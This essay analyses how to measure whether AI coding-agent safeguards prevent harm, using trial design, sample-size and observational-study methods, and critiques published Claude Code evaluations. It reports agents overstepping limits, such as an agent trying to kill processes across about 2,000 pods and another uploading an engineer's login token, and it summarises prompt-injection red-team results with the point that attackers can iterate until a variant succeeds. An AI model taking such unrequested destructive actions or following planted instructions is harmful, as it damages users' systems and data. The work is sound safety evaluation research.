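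The estimated collision rate depends directly on how often children are assumed to run out. If they really do so on 1 trip in 1,000, the true rate is 20 collisions per million trips, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the mistake. Real driving can supply this frequency in fairly few trips, because children run out much more often than they are hit. A million real trips would include only about two collisions but about 100 cases of a child running out, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 20%.

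The example also assumes that the other trips are safe. The 5,000 simulated trips without a child had no collisions, but their collision rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 600 per million, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore saves so many runs only if the tester already knows which conditions are dangerous. For an agent safeguard, a tester could run extra sessions with vague requests or shared folders, but would need usage records to weight the results by how often such sessions occur, and some other way to find dangers that nobody had listed.

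### What 720 failed attacks show

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test three Claude models against hidden malicious instructions. With the automated check on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. If the attempts on a model were independent, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate against it would be 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. An attack that fails once will probably fail again, because the hidden instructions and the task are the same. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that such a test is worth is

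*effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, all 720 runs count. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 131 runs, and the bound is 2.3%. If it is 1, they are worth 72, and the bound is about 4%. The test itself can't show which value is right, because every attempt had the same result. The cautious bound for new scenarios is therefore about 4%.

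Repeating a scenario helps to catch attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works one time in ten would go unnoticed in 90% of single runs but in only 35% of sets of ten runs. Still, a tester who can do 720 runs and wants to make a claim about new scenarios should use 720 different ones.

The clean record also says little about how much the check contributed. Without it, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. At that rate, a check that did nothing would still have had about an even chance of a clean record in 720 independent attempts. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about its automated review. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the review on, or about 137 and 42 out of 720. (OpenAI has since updated the review.)

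The 0.4% and the 4% apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, which the testers had optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They don't bound what a new attacker could achieve, because a real attacker can optimize against the current model and keep trying. By the rule of three, if one variation in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent tries has a 95% chance of finding one that does, and can then reuse it against many people. The test also doesn't cover harm that an agent does by mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder.

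### When one harm outweighs thousands

A test can measure common, minor harms well and still fail to rule out a disaster. Anthropic grades the severity of an agent's actions from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran, but one such event could do more harm than thousands of overwritten scratch files.

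The average loss per session is the sum, over all kinds of harm, of probability times size. With invented numbers for a test of 10,000 sessions:

| Harm | Times seen | Loss each time | Average loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 1 hour | 0.002 hours |
| Disaster | 0 | 10,000 hours | Anywhere from 0 to 3 hours |

The upper bound on expected loss from disasters is 3/10,000 × 10,000 hours, or 3 hours per session, which is 1,500 times the measured loss from small harms. Lowering the bound to 0.002 hours by testing alone would take 15 million clean sessions. Backups that limited any loss to 10 hours would lower it to 0.003 hours with no extra testing, provided the agent could not delete the backups too.

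## What would a pragmatic trial of an agent safeguard look like?

In a pragmatic trial, researchers would randomly assign teams or accounts to work on their own projects with or without a safeguard, then compare harm and lost time between the groups. Users could switch the safeguard off, but the researchers would still count them in their original group. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. It would have to be large, because detecting that a safeguard halves a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions takes about 470,000 sessions per group.

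### Two purposes for a trial

In 1967, Schwartz and Lellouch argued that randomized trials serve two purposes, as Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) recount in *The PRECIS-2 tool*. An explanatory trial tests a treatment in an idealized setting, to give it the best chance of showing a benefit. A pragmatic trial takes place in usual care and helps someone decide whether to provide the treatment. Schwartz and Lellouch thought researchers often wanted to inform decisions about usual care but designed explanatory trials by default.

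*A pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary (PRECIS)* (2009) introduced a tool for avoiding this mismatch. Its successor, PRECIS-2, divides a trial's design into nine domains. The designers first decide which purpose their trial serves. They then score their choice in each domain from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) and revise the choices that don't fit that purpose. For example, Loudon and colleagues give a 2 for eligibility to a trial for Bell's palsy, a weakness of one side of the face, because a hospital specialist had to confirm each patient's eligibility, whereas family doctors usually diagnose the condition by themselves.

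The scores measure only how well a trial's results apply to usual care. A trial could score 5 in every domain and still produce a wrong result because of poor randomization.

Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017) tested agreement between raters in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*. Nineteen experienced trialists independently scored up to 15 trial protocols each. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was above 0.65 in seven domains. The raters found recruitment and flexibility of adherence difficult to score. Every domain separated pragmatic from explanatory trials better than chance, but this was measured against the overall judgment of two of the tool's own developers.

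Scores can also change when the trial doesn't. In an American program, five lead investigators scored their own trials twice, 14 months apart. They changed 24 of 45 scores, but only three of these changes reflected a change in the trial, so a difference of one point means little.

*Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) adapts the tool for trials that try to change what health professionals do, for example through training or feedback. This version suits a trial of an employer's campaign to make engineers keep a safeguard on. Norton and colleagues tried it on four protocols but did not formally test its reliability.

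### The nine domains for a safeguard

The domains translate to agent safeguards as follows:

| Domain | Very explanatory (1) | Very pragmatic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only experienced users with well-run projects | Anyone who would get the safeguard at release |
| Recruitment | Paid recruits | Users who join through the ordinary product |
| Setting | A test environment | Users' own projects, in many kinds of workplace |
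| Organization | Extra training and a safety team on call | The usual documentation and support |
| Flexibility of delivery | One fixed version with fixed settings | Users and administrators adjust it as usual |
| Flexibility of adherence | Users can't switch it off, or get reminders to heed it | Users may override it or switch it off |
| Follow-up | Observers and frequent surveys | Records that the product already keeps |
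| Primary outcome | Decisions about planted commands | Lost files, leaked secrets and repair time |
| Primary analysis | Only people who kept the safeguard on | Everyone, in the group they started in |

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, would score roughly like this:

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
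| Eligibility | 2 | Professional testers are only a narrow part of Claude Code's users |
| Recruitment | 1 | A research vendor hired and paid them |
| Setting | 1 | They worked in an environment built for the study |
| Organization | 3 | The prompts were ordinary, but a vendor ran the sessions |
| Flexibility of delivery | 2 | The researchers fixed the one prompt that counted |
| Flexibility of adherence | 2 | Nobody urged testers to read carefully, but all of them got the planted prompt |
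| Follow-up | 2 | Testers knew that someone was evaluating them |
| Primary outcome | 2 | They approved or refused a command that could not run |
| Primary analysis | 5 | The results include all 1,053 testers |

Another rater's scores might differ by a point in places, but the experiment is clearly closer to the explanatory end. An explanatory design suits the question of whether people can spot a dangerous command. But Anthropic also used the result, along with other tests, to justify a new default for ordinary users, and pragmatic trials are meant for that kind of decision. It would help to know what happens when people work with one safeguard or the other for months.

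### A design that would score 4 or 5

Suppose the maker of a coding agent wants to know whether an automated action check reduces harm among customers who now use permission prompts or have switched them off. It invites all its business customers to take part and randomly selects half of the teams that agree. The check becomes the default for those teams for six months, while the other teams keep their current arrangements. Nobody gets extra training, and administrators can change the settings as usual. Recruitment would score 4 because asking for consent adds a step, and follow-up would score 4 because someone has to search sessions for harm. The other domains could score 5.

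*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends holding the model version fixed during a trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but few customers would use the same version for six months. A reasonable compromise is to update the agent in both groups on the same day and record which version each session used.

The same guidelines recommend choosing the unit of randomization according to how effects spread between participants. Engineers on a team share code and copy each other's standing rules. If only one of them has the check, the check may prevent the loss of a shared folder that the others also need, which makes the comparison group look safer. Randomizing whole teams prevents most of this spillover. For people who work alone, randomizing accounts is enough.

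Randomizing individual actions would produce much more data from each user. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), each time a customer service agent proposed a tool call, a program randomly chose whether to run it directly or have a stronger AI model review it first. With one small agent model, review raised task success when the agent was canceling orders or changing items, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive.

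One set of 2,280 randomized runs was also used to estimate the effects of nine policies, such as reviewing only calls that looked up order details. For every policy, the estimate's confidence interval overlapped with the interval from 456 new runs that followed the policy. This is an efficient way to decide which actions to review.

The method assumes that one run doesn't affect another. This is reasonable for simulated customers but not for people, who may switch the check off after a false alarm. Randomly choosing which actions to review would also give users an unpredictable safeguard that no company would sell. The experiment measured task success with small models, not harm to users. Sawarni and colleagues suggest following up promising results with separate randomized trials.

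### Counting everyone as assigned

Leaving out users who switched the safeguard off would spoil the comparison, because they may have the riskiest work. Suppose the comparison group has 100 harmful events. In the other group, a quarter of sessions run with the check off, and these would produce 50 of the 100 events. The check halves the remaining 50, so that group has 75 events in all:

| Comparison | Apparent reduction in harm |
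|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned (75 events against 100) | 25% |
| Only sessions with the check on, against the whole comparison group | 67% |

The 67% arises because the sessions with the check on had 25 events in three-quarters of the time, equivalent to 33 over the full time. That figure is too high even as a measure of the check's effect when it is on, because the check then halves harm. The 25% is the right figure for a company deciding whether to make the check the default. Researchers can estimate the effect on people who keep the check on as a secondary result, using methods that preserve the random assignment.

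### Harm, repairs and lost work

The researchers have to define harm before the trial starts. In Anthropic's internal log, one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. The upload did damage only if someone could misuse the token, and the database change was only an attempt. Anthropic has graded both the severity of each action and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A trial could use both scales and count an action as harm only if it exceeds a set severity and the user had not requested it. The graders should not know which group a session came from, so someone has to remove the check's messages before grading begins.

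Besides harm, the trial should measure the time that users spend on repairs, prompts and false alarms. With invented numbers for 10,000 sessions:

| Effect of replacing prompts with the check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Harmful events fall from 1 to 0.5, at 40 hours of repair each | 20 saved |
| 500 false alarms, at 3 minutes each | 25 lost |
| 100,000 fewer prompts, at 3 seconds each | 83 saved |

Without the last row, the check would seem to waste time. The difference in interruptions can be large. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 of the 720 reviewed actions ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. Set-up time also matters. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts, but their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower.

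### Stepped rollouts

In a stepped rollout, every team eventually gets the safeguard, but a random draw decides when. With four groups of teams, the schedule could look like this:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

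A staggered rollout, in which groups get the safeguard at different times, suits companies that already release features gradually. It is also easier to defend because every group eventually gets the safeguard. The analysis has to compare groups with and without the safeguard in the same month, because most use with the safeguard happens late in the trial, when the agent itself may have improved.

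Suppose the safeguard does nothing, but a new model introduced in month 4 cuts harmful events from 10 to 5 per group per month. Pooling all the months gives an average of 9.5 events with the safeguard off and 6.5 with it on, so the safeguard seems to prevent 32% of harm. Comparing groups within the same month shows no difference, though this isn't possible in months 1 and 5, when all groups have the same setting.

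Anthropic released auto mode in stages but did not randomize who got it when. Large companies kept the old default for longer than customers on several other plans, and these groups differ in many ways besides their safeguards. Randomizing the starting week within each plan would have given a fair comparison with little extra work.

### How many sessions

The standard formula for the number of sessions in each group is

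*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sessions with harm in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real difference. If the safeguard cuts harm from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000, n is about 470,000. Researchers would expect about 47 harmful sessions in the control group and 24 in the safeguard group.

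Several things can raise this number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-positive risk of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would require about 800,000 sessions per group. If graders find only half the harm, the original number doubles. If users who switch the safeguard off reduce its effect from 50% to 25%, the original number rises to about 2.2 million.

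Randomizing teams also raises it, because sessions from one team resemble each other, like repeated runs of one attack scenario. The number of sessions has to be multiplied by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of sessions per team and ρ the correlation between them:

| Sessions per team | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 472,000 | 480,000 | 560,000 |
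| 200 | 480,000 | 565,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 518,000 | 941,000 | 5.2 million |

For a harm this rare, even these small correlations mean large differences between teams. At ρ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the teams' harm rates is as large as the average rate, and at 0.01 it is ten times as large. The highest value is possible if a few teams with risky settings suffer most of the harm. It is therefore better to recruit many small teams than a few big ones.

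A large company could collect enough sessions. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models by how people use them, recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week. At that rate, collecting two groups of 470,000 sessions would take a little over seven weeks. Searching the sessions for harm would probably be harder than collecting them.

Arena also runs the closest thing to a randomized field test of a safeguard. It randomly assigns a model to each live session and compares results such as user approval, response to corrections and recovery from failed commands. None of its five published measures covers unauthorized harm. Arena plans to randomize other parts of the agent, which could include a safeguard. But it randomizes each session separately, so one person might have the safeguard in the morning and not in the afternoon.

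### Planted actions and near misses

A trial can be much smaller if the outcome it measures happens more often. Researchers can increase the frequency by planting actions that look dangerous but do nothing, as Anthropic did with its testers. About 200 planted actions per group are enough to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 90% one, if the actions are independent.

Planted actions measure only the catch rate, not how many harmful actions agents attempt or how many bypass the safeguard. They may also be easier to recognize than real ones. Planting them makes hazards more common, which can make people more vigilant. Researchers can limit this effect by planting them rarely, as the hospital mammogram study did with cancers. A user who approves a planted deletion and loses nothing may conclude that approving is safe, so the researchers should explain afterward that the deletion was planted.

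Near misses are real events that almost caused harm, such as a deletion that the user interrupted or reversed from a backup. They are more common than serious losses, but the safeguard itself changes their number. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions in each group. Without the safeguard, users interrupt 10 and the other 90 do damage. With it, 90 are blocked and 10 do damage. If blocked and interrupted actions both count as near misses, the group with the safeguard has nine times as many, despite suffering far less damage. Researchers should therefore report near misses alongside actual harm and never as a substitute for it.

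### When is it fair to withhold a safeguard?

Withholding a treatment is easiest to defend when informed people are unsure whether it does more good than harm, which medical researchers call equipoise. For clearly dangerous commands, the tester experiment leaves little doubt that the automated check does better than a typical person responding to a prompt, so it would be hard to justify taking the check away from people who already rely on it. Its advantage is less certain in high-stakes work. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves, so a trial there could fairly assign some teams to the check and others to careful manual approval.

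Even when there is real doubt about whether the safeguard helps, the comparison group should have backups and be free to turn it on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also calls for informed consent, preset limits for pausing or stopping the trial, and offering the comparison group the AI tool afterward. If researchers deceive participants, for example with planted commands, an ethics board has to approve the deception and the researchers have to explain it later. Users' consent doesn't cover everyone at risk, because an agent can delete the records of customers who have never heard of the trial. A trial that withholds protection should exclude tasks that put such people at risk.

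If the check ran in the comparison group without blocking anything, researchers could count dangerous attempts the same way in both groups. But the company would then be warned that an agent was about to destroy something and let it continue. The company could instead block the most severe actions in both groups, though researchers would then learn nothing about how well the check prevents those actions.

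A trial that compares two safeguards leaves no one unprotected. Yan compared three ways of granting permission, and Hossain and colleagues compared four prompt designs, though both used simulated work. In the field, comparing two safeguards takes more sessions than comparing one with no safeguard, because the difference between groups is smaller. If a harm would otherwise occur in 1 in 10,000 sessions, and one safeguard prevents 50% of it and the other 60%, telling them apart takes about 7 million sessions per group. The trial also wouldn't measure how much harm either safeguard prevents compared with no safeguard.

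### Occasional trials to check cheaper tests

Trials are too slow to run for every release. A post published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposes running them perhaps twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers use in between. Its author helped run an eight-week trial, during which companies released four new leading models. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but access to them did not significantly improve the novices' success across the three core tasks combined.

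The trial cost $1.9 million, between the two biology benchmarks in METR's post ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Staff were harder to find than money, since a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. The post limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse if a later trial finds a problem. An automated check that runs on the company's own servers meets this condition because the company can tighten it at any time, though users may not be able to recover files they lose in the meantime.

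Each safeguard trial could include two or three versions of a check with different benchmark scores. If the version with the best score also prevented the most harm, developers would have more reason to trust the benchmark until the next trial. Adding another AI model to the laboratory trial would have taken little extra effort once the participants were there, but in a field trial of rare harm, each extra version requires at least another 470,000 sessions.

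## Can deployment records show what a safeguard does without a trial?

Records of ordinary use can show what a safeguard does if they cover all sessions and if researchers can account for why some sessions had the safeguard and others did not. Anthropic's published comparison of Claude Code sessions meets neither condition. It covers only sessions that a safety system had flagged for review. Among those, serious harm was less common with the automated check than with permission prompts, but the direction of the difference across all sessions is uncertain. A better study is possible because the check became the default on some plans weeks before it did on others.

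### Writing the protocol first

Medical researchers often have many records but no trial. In target trial emulation, they write the protocol of the randomized trial they would run if they could, then copy each part as closely as the records allow. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) divides the protocol into seven parts: eligibility, the strategies to compare, assignment, follow-up, the outcome, the effect of interest (the causal contrast) and the analysis.

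Their example is whether hormone therapy after menopause changes the risk of breast cancer over five years. The trial would enroll women within five years of menopause who had never had cancer and had taken no hormones for two years. It would randomly assign them to start estrogen plus progestin or to take no hormones. With insurance records, researchers find women who meet the same conditions, group them by whether they start the therapy, and follow them from that point. They identify breast cancer by a diagnosis code, which they have to check against medical records because a doctor may enter it when cancer is only suspected.

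Records can't reproduce a trial with a placebo or strict supervision, so researchers normally use them to imitate a pragmatic trial. The closest they can get to analysing everyone by assigned group is to compare all the women who started the therapy with all those who didn't, whatever they did later. Researchers can also estimate the effect of staying on the therapy, but they must adjust further because the women who stop may differ from those who continue.

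Writing out a protocol reveals comparisons that no trial could make. For example, some earlier studies compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them, but no trial could assign someone to have been taking hormones for years. The therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women started it, so the most susceptible women may already have dropped out of the group of current users. According to Hernán and Robins, this may be one reason the studies missed the increased risk.

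### Confounding and immortal time

Confounding is the distortion that arises when the groups being compared already differ in ways that affect the outcome. Random assignment prevents systematic differences of this kind. Without it, researchers can match each person who starts a treatment with a similar person who doesn't, or give some people more weight so that the groups resemble each other. Both methods correct only for recorded differences.

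Hernán and Robins suggest two ways to detect remaining confounding. One is to look at an outcome that the treatment can't affect, such as pneumonia in the hormone study. The other is to compare women who stop the therapy with women who continue. If both starting and stopping seem to lower the risk, at least one of the comparisons is unfair.

Immortal time bias can occur even without confounding. It arises when a study's definitions guarantee that some people can't have the outcome for part of the follow-up. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a study of aspirin after colon cancer surgery that counts people as aspirin users only if they fill three prescriptions, which takes at least a year.

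Suppose aspirin does nothing and 10% of the surviving patients die each year. The true five-year death rate is 41% with or without aspirin. But anyone in the aspirin group must have survived the first year, so that group's death rate is only 34%. If people who died after one or two prescriptions count as nonusers, the gap widens further. Researchers can avoid this bias by grouping people by what they do at the start of follow-up.

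Mistakes of this kind are common. In *Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data*, 19 of 77 studies failed to align eligibility, the start of treatment and the start of follow-up. A study of an agent safeguard would make the same mistake if it defined users as people who had completed 50 sessions with the safeguard. That definition would exclude anyone who lost files in the third session and went back to permission prompts.

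Agent records do have one advantage over records of routine medical care because each session has a definite start, when one permission mode is in force. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* points out that in routine care there is often no single moment when patients who start a drug and patients who don't are equally under consideration for it.

### How closely emulations match real trials

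*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. The researchers registered each protocol before analyzing the data and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang) later reviewed 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE.

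| Trials and their emulations | Pairs | Correlation between results | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close emulations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, loose emulations | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, closer emulations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

An emulation was loose if, for example, the claims recorded the outcome poorly or the trial started treatment in the hospital, where claims don't show which drugs patients receive. The RCT-DUPLICATE team devised the split between close and loose emulations only during the project, which may exaggerate the contrast. The team also selected trials that looked feasible to copy. The lower correlation across all 106 pairs is probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

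The last column is a lenient test, because an imprecise estimate can pass it. In DAPA-CKD, a trial in chronic kidney disease, the drug reduced the rate of the outcome by 39%. The emulation estimated a 20% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 48% reduction to a 26% increase. The two results count as agreeing, although the emulation alone would not have shown that the drug worked.

Adjustment can remove a lot of confounding. In the emulation of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had a 43% lower rate of cardiovascular events before adjustment and an 18% lower rate after it. In the trial itself, the rate was 13% lower. But an adjusted estimate can still point in the wrong direction. In IMPACT, a trial for chronic lung disease, the treatment lowered the rate of the outcome by 15%, while the emulation showed a 13% increase even after patients were matched on a hundred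 characteristics.

The team also emulated two trials before their results were public, so it could not have adjusted its methods to match those results. It estimated the ratios of the groups' event rates as 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later found 0.98 and 1.28. Both estimates were close, although the second trial's result was very imprecise.

This evidence may not apply to agent safeguards. Drugs account for 93% of the pairs in the 2026 review, which excluded behavioral, educational and policy measures because they depend heavily on context. A permission prompt is more like those measures than like a drug. On the other hand, an agent's session log can contain every command, whereas insurance claims contain only what someone billed for.

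In September 2025, JAMA published a reporting standard for such studies, the TARGET statement (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*). Its 21 items require authors to describe each part of the target trial and how they copied that part with their data. The statement also discourages the phrase "emulated trial", because readers may think the study was randomized.

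### The Claude Code comparison

Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at a severity of 7 or more out of 10 (such as deleting rows from a live database), occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

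A protocol table shows how far this is from a trial:

| Part | Trial one would run | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | All sessions of users who could have either safeguard | Flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data |
| Strategies | Start the session with prompts or with the check | Manual approval or the check |
| Assignment | Random | Users or their administrators chose |
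| Follow-up | From the first request until a week after the session | The session itself |
| Outcome | Serious unrequested harm, which people grade without knowing the safeguard | Serious unrequested harm, which a model graded |
| Contrast | Share of all sessions with harm, by starting safeguard | Share of flagged sessions with harm |
| Analysis | Everyone as assigned | Two percentages, with no reported adjustment |

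The users' choice of safeguard could produce the whole gap. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who follow this advice keep their most dangerous work under manual approval. Suppose the two safeguards work equally well, and serious harm occurs in 50 of 10,000 sessions on live systems and 5 of 10,000 other sessions. If 40% of manual sessions but only 10% of automatic ones involve live systems, the rates are 23 and 9.5 per 10,000. Manual approval would then look 2.4 times as dangerous, close to the ratio of 2.6 in Anthropic's figures. Comparing manual and automatic sessions only on live systems would remove the difference, provided the records identify those sessions.

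Other confounders could work in the opposite direction. People use the check for longer tasks, which contain more actions that can go wrong, so a comparison per session may understate its benefit. Access also differed, because the check started in March as a preview on the Team plan and Anthropic opened it to all users only on July 10, after the comparison period. According to Anthropic, the check worked with only two models at launch and was off by default in the desktop app. The groups may therefore have differed in their plans, models and employers.

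"Manually approved" may also describe sessions in which users approved few actions. By June, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it classified sessions that began with the check but returned to prompts after repeated blocks. If it counted them as manual, some of the most hazardous sessions that began with the check would make manual approval look less safe. Classifying sessions by their starting mode would avoid this.

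A model used as the grader could also mistake a vague request for consent, as the check sometimes did in Anthropic's tests, and record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for. The results would then omit the check's own misses but might still include harm that people had approved carelessly.

### Counting only flagged sessions

Selecting flagged sessions is the most serious weakness, because sessions are flagged after they start and the safeguard may affect which ones are flagged. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes a similar flaw in a comparison of two approaches to knee replacement. The comparison included only patients who supplied information 12 months after surgery, which biases the result if the type of surgery affects who responds and response is related to recovery.

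Invented totals show what this could do to Anthropic's result:

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 96 |
| Known harm per 10,000 sessions | 6.3 | 9.6 |

The ranking reverses if the system flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen because longer sessions give it more to flag, or because it flags dangerous attempts that the check then blocks. Those blocked sessions would count as harmless and lower the check's percentage, even if the number of other sessions ending in harm stayed the same.

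The error could equally favor manual approval. If the system flagged automatic sessions half as often as manual ones, the automatic sessions would have 81% less known harm, compared with 62% less at equal flagging rates. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions behind each percentage, so outsiders can't calculate the overall rates or their margins of error.

The number of sessions under each safeguard, and the number flagged, would settle whether the ranking holds for known harm. Estimating the remaining harm requires a large random sample of unflagged sessions. If 3,000 unflagged manual sessions contained no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three. At that rate, 99 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions would be harmful, more than the 63 already known.

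To deal with confounding, researchers would also need to know each session's starting conditions, such as the plan, the model, the kind of project and the account's history of harm. To check the model's grades, people should grade a sample of sessions without knowing which safeguard was in use. Companies that use Claude Code can already export permission decisions and mode changes, with an identifier that links all events triggered by one request (Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*).

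Adjustment can't always make records support a causal conclusion. In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) advise against drawing one when key confounders are missing, or when the way events get recorded depends strongly on the events themselves and nobody can model that dependence. By this standard, Anthropic's two percentages describe its flagged sessions but can't support a causal claim about the check.

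### The August change of default

The new default of August 14 covered the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall (2026), in *PSA*). Enterprise customers and users of the API, the interface for software developers, kept the old default until version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates version 2.1.277 to September 18, so version 2.1.283 came out after that. For at least five weeks, therefore, the check was more common on some plans than on others because of Anthropic's decision rather than users' preferences.

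A difference-in-differences analysis uses the plans that did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway:

*effect = (after − before, plans that changed) − (after − before, plans that did not)*

With invented numbers of harmful sessions per 100,000:

| Plans | Before August 7 | August 14 to September 18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Enterprise and API | 8 | 6 | −2 |

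Harmful sessions fell by 5 per 100,000 on the plans that got the new default and by 2 on the plans that kept the old one, perhaps because of a better model. Subtracting the second decline from the first leaves an effect of 3 per 100,000, which a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate as 5. The "before" period has to end by August 7, when Anthropic announced the change and stopped charging users on the affected plans for the check's extra computation, because either could have led people to switch before the default changed.

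The calculation assumes that, without the new default, harm would have changed by the same amount on both sets of plans. If harm would instead have fallen by the same proportion, the drop from 8 to 6 implies that 12 would have become 9, and the effect is only 2.

The assumption could fail if a new model reached some plans first, or if Anthropic changed how it searches one group's sessions for harm. Enterprise administrators could already make the check their default, and if many did so in these weeks, the contrast between the plans would shrink. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) also lists the assumption of no spillover between people, which fails if engineers on different plans work on the same servers.

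Researchers normally test the main assumption by seeing whether the two groups followed similar trends for a long time beforehand. That is difficult here because the check was not available to everyone until July 10, leaving only four weeks of stable conditions. But *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that the new default did not apply to headless runs, which scripts start without an interactive window. The default should therefore not have changed harm in headless runs on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If harm fell as much in those runs as in interactive sessions, something else was probably responsible.

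### The default as near-random variation

Few people choose when to open an account by looking up a permission setting. Accounts opened just before and just after August 14 should therefore be similar apart from the default, which works almost like a lottery. Economists and epidemiologists call such a factor an instrumental variable, and the calculation is

*effect of the check = change in harm rate / change in share of sessions with the check*

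Suppose a new default raises the share of new accounts' sessions that use the check from 20% to 70%, and harm falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 sessions. The default changed whether the check was used in half of the sessions. That half accounts for the whole reduction of 2, so the check prevents 4 harmful sessions per 100,000 among them. The estimate applies only to these sessions, not to those of people who would have turned the check on anyway or who keep it off whatever the default is.

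This calculation requires three assumptions:

- The accounts opened before and after the change are alike. News of the change might attract people who want to leave an agent running unattended.
- The default affects harm only by changing which safeguard people use. A notice about the change might also remind them to make backups.
- Nobody avoids the check because it has become the default.

A narrow date window makes the accounts more similar but leaves fewer of them. Both designs also need many sessions. If harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions and the check halves that rate, the standard sample-size formula gives about 1.1 million sessions for each of the four cells in the difference-in-differences table, compared with 470,000 per group in a randomized trial. If the default moves only half of the sessions to the check, harm falls by a quarter and each cell needs about 4.7 million sessions.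 Differences between accounts would raise these numbers.

The choice of unit can also change the answer. People who stop approving each action may combine several short sessions into one long one, which raises harm per session without raising total harm. They may also do more work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check complete about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters might have completed more anyway. If output did rise by 25% and harm per change fell by 20%, total harm would stay the same (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). A study should therefore report harm per account per week as well as per session.

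Counting every session separately also gives heavy users more influence. In *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) simulated a drug that worked better in mild than in severe disease. When patients could enter the study twice, later entries included more severe cases, and the drug looked less effective than in a trial where everyone entered once. Reweighting the entries to match the original mix of patients removed the difference. Similarly, researchers could weight Claude Code sessions so that each account counts equally.

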